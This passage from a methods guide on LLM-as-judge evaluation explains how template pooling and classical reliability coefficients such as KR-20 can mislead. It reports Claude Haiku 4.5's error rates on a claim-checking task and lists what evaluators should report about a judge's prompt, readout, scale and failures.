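Pooling scores across templates can create score differences between equally good models. Suppose one template gives the same texts an average score of 4.2 and another gives them 3.6. If the judge grades 80% of model X's answers but only 20% of model Y's with the first template, and the rest with the second, X will average 4.08 and Y 3.72. Grading half of each model's answers with each template would remove the false difference, but the average would still mix two protocols.

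### Reliability that comes from the texts

A high reliability coefficient, which evaluators sometimes cite to defend a judge, may reflect the texts more than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* demonstrates this with 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and the researchers knew which claims each answer contained because they had constructed the answers for the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each claim was present and was wrong in 4.72% of its usable verdicts.

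In the study, KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Even a perfect judge would have had almost the same mediocre reliability, because KR-20 depends largely on how much the answers differ in the number of claims they contain.

Simulations with the same error rate gave an average KR-20 of 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality and 0.68 when their quality varied widely. In another comparison, a judge with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on varied answers, while a judge with a 10% error rate had 0.451 on more uniform ones, so choosing the judge with the higher KR-20 would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

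Errors can even raise reliability if they occur together. When the study added random errors to the correct verdicts at the same rates as Claude's, KR-20 averaged 0.470. With Claude's actual errors, it was 0.522, because those errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which made the verdicts look more consistent.

The same problem affects marginal reliability. Choi and colleagues interpret a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that the value also depends on how much the texts differ. The objection could apply to their dialogue data, where all seven judges had values between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether replies were understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have found little difference between them.

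### What to report

A judge's score is hard to interpret without a record of how the evaluator obtained it. The following details would let a reader repeat the measurement and decide which comparisons it supports:

| Part of the measurement | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Template | the full prompt, including chat markers, the order of the rubric and any model answer; whether the graded text is in the user's message or the assistant's turn |
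| Readout | mode, mean or written score; whether the judge reasoned first; the number of samples and the temperature; for probabilities, the total on the permitted scores |
| Scale | the lowest and highest scores, the permitted steps, any conversion, and how often the judge used each score |
| Failures | how many replies contained no usable score, and how the evaluator counted them |
| Sensitivity | the average shift and the rank correlation under at least one other prompt |

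Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, so it matters which turn contains the text. The distribution of scores shows ceilings, such as the one on the 0–5 range, where most answers tied. Any reliability coefficient should come with the spread of the texts' quality, preferably measured by human grades.

Unreadable verdicts can matter more than the choice of readout. If an answer needs five of the ten claims to pass, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers with usable verdicts. But for 30 of the 210 answers, its output did not contain ten clear verdicts, and counting those as errors lowers the figure to 79.5%. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on debates between judges, the program recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log when this happened, so they could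 not tell how much of the later change in accuracy came from the debate.

If the scores will decide which texts pass, the report should also give the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected texts for the exact prompt and readout used, because a strong bias may not show in the overall error rate. Claude wrongly accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a cutoff on its scores would let through more answers than the same cutoff on correct scores.
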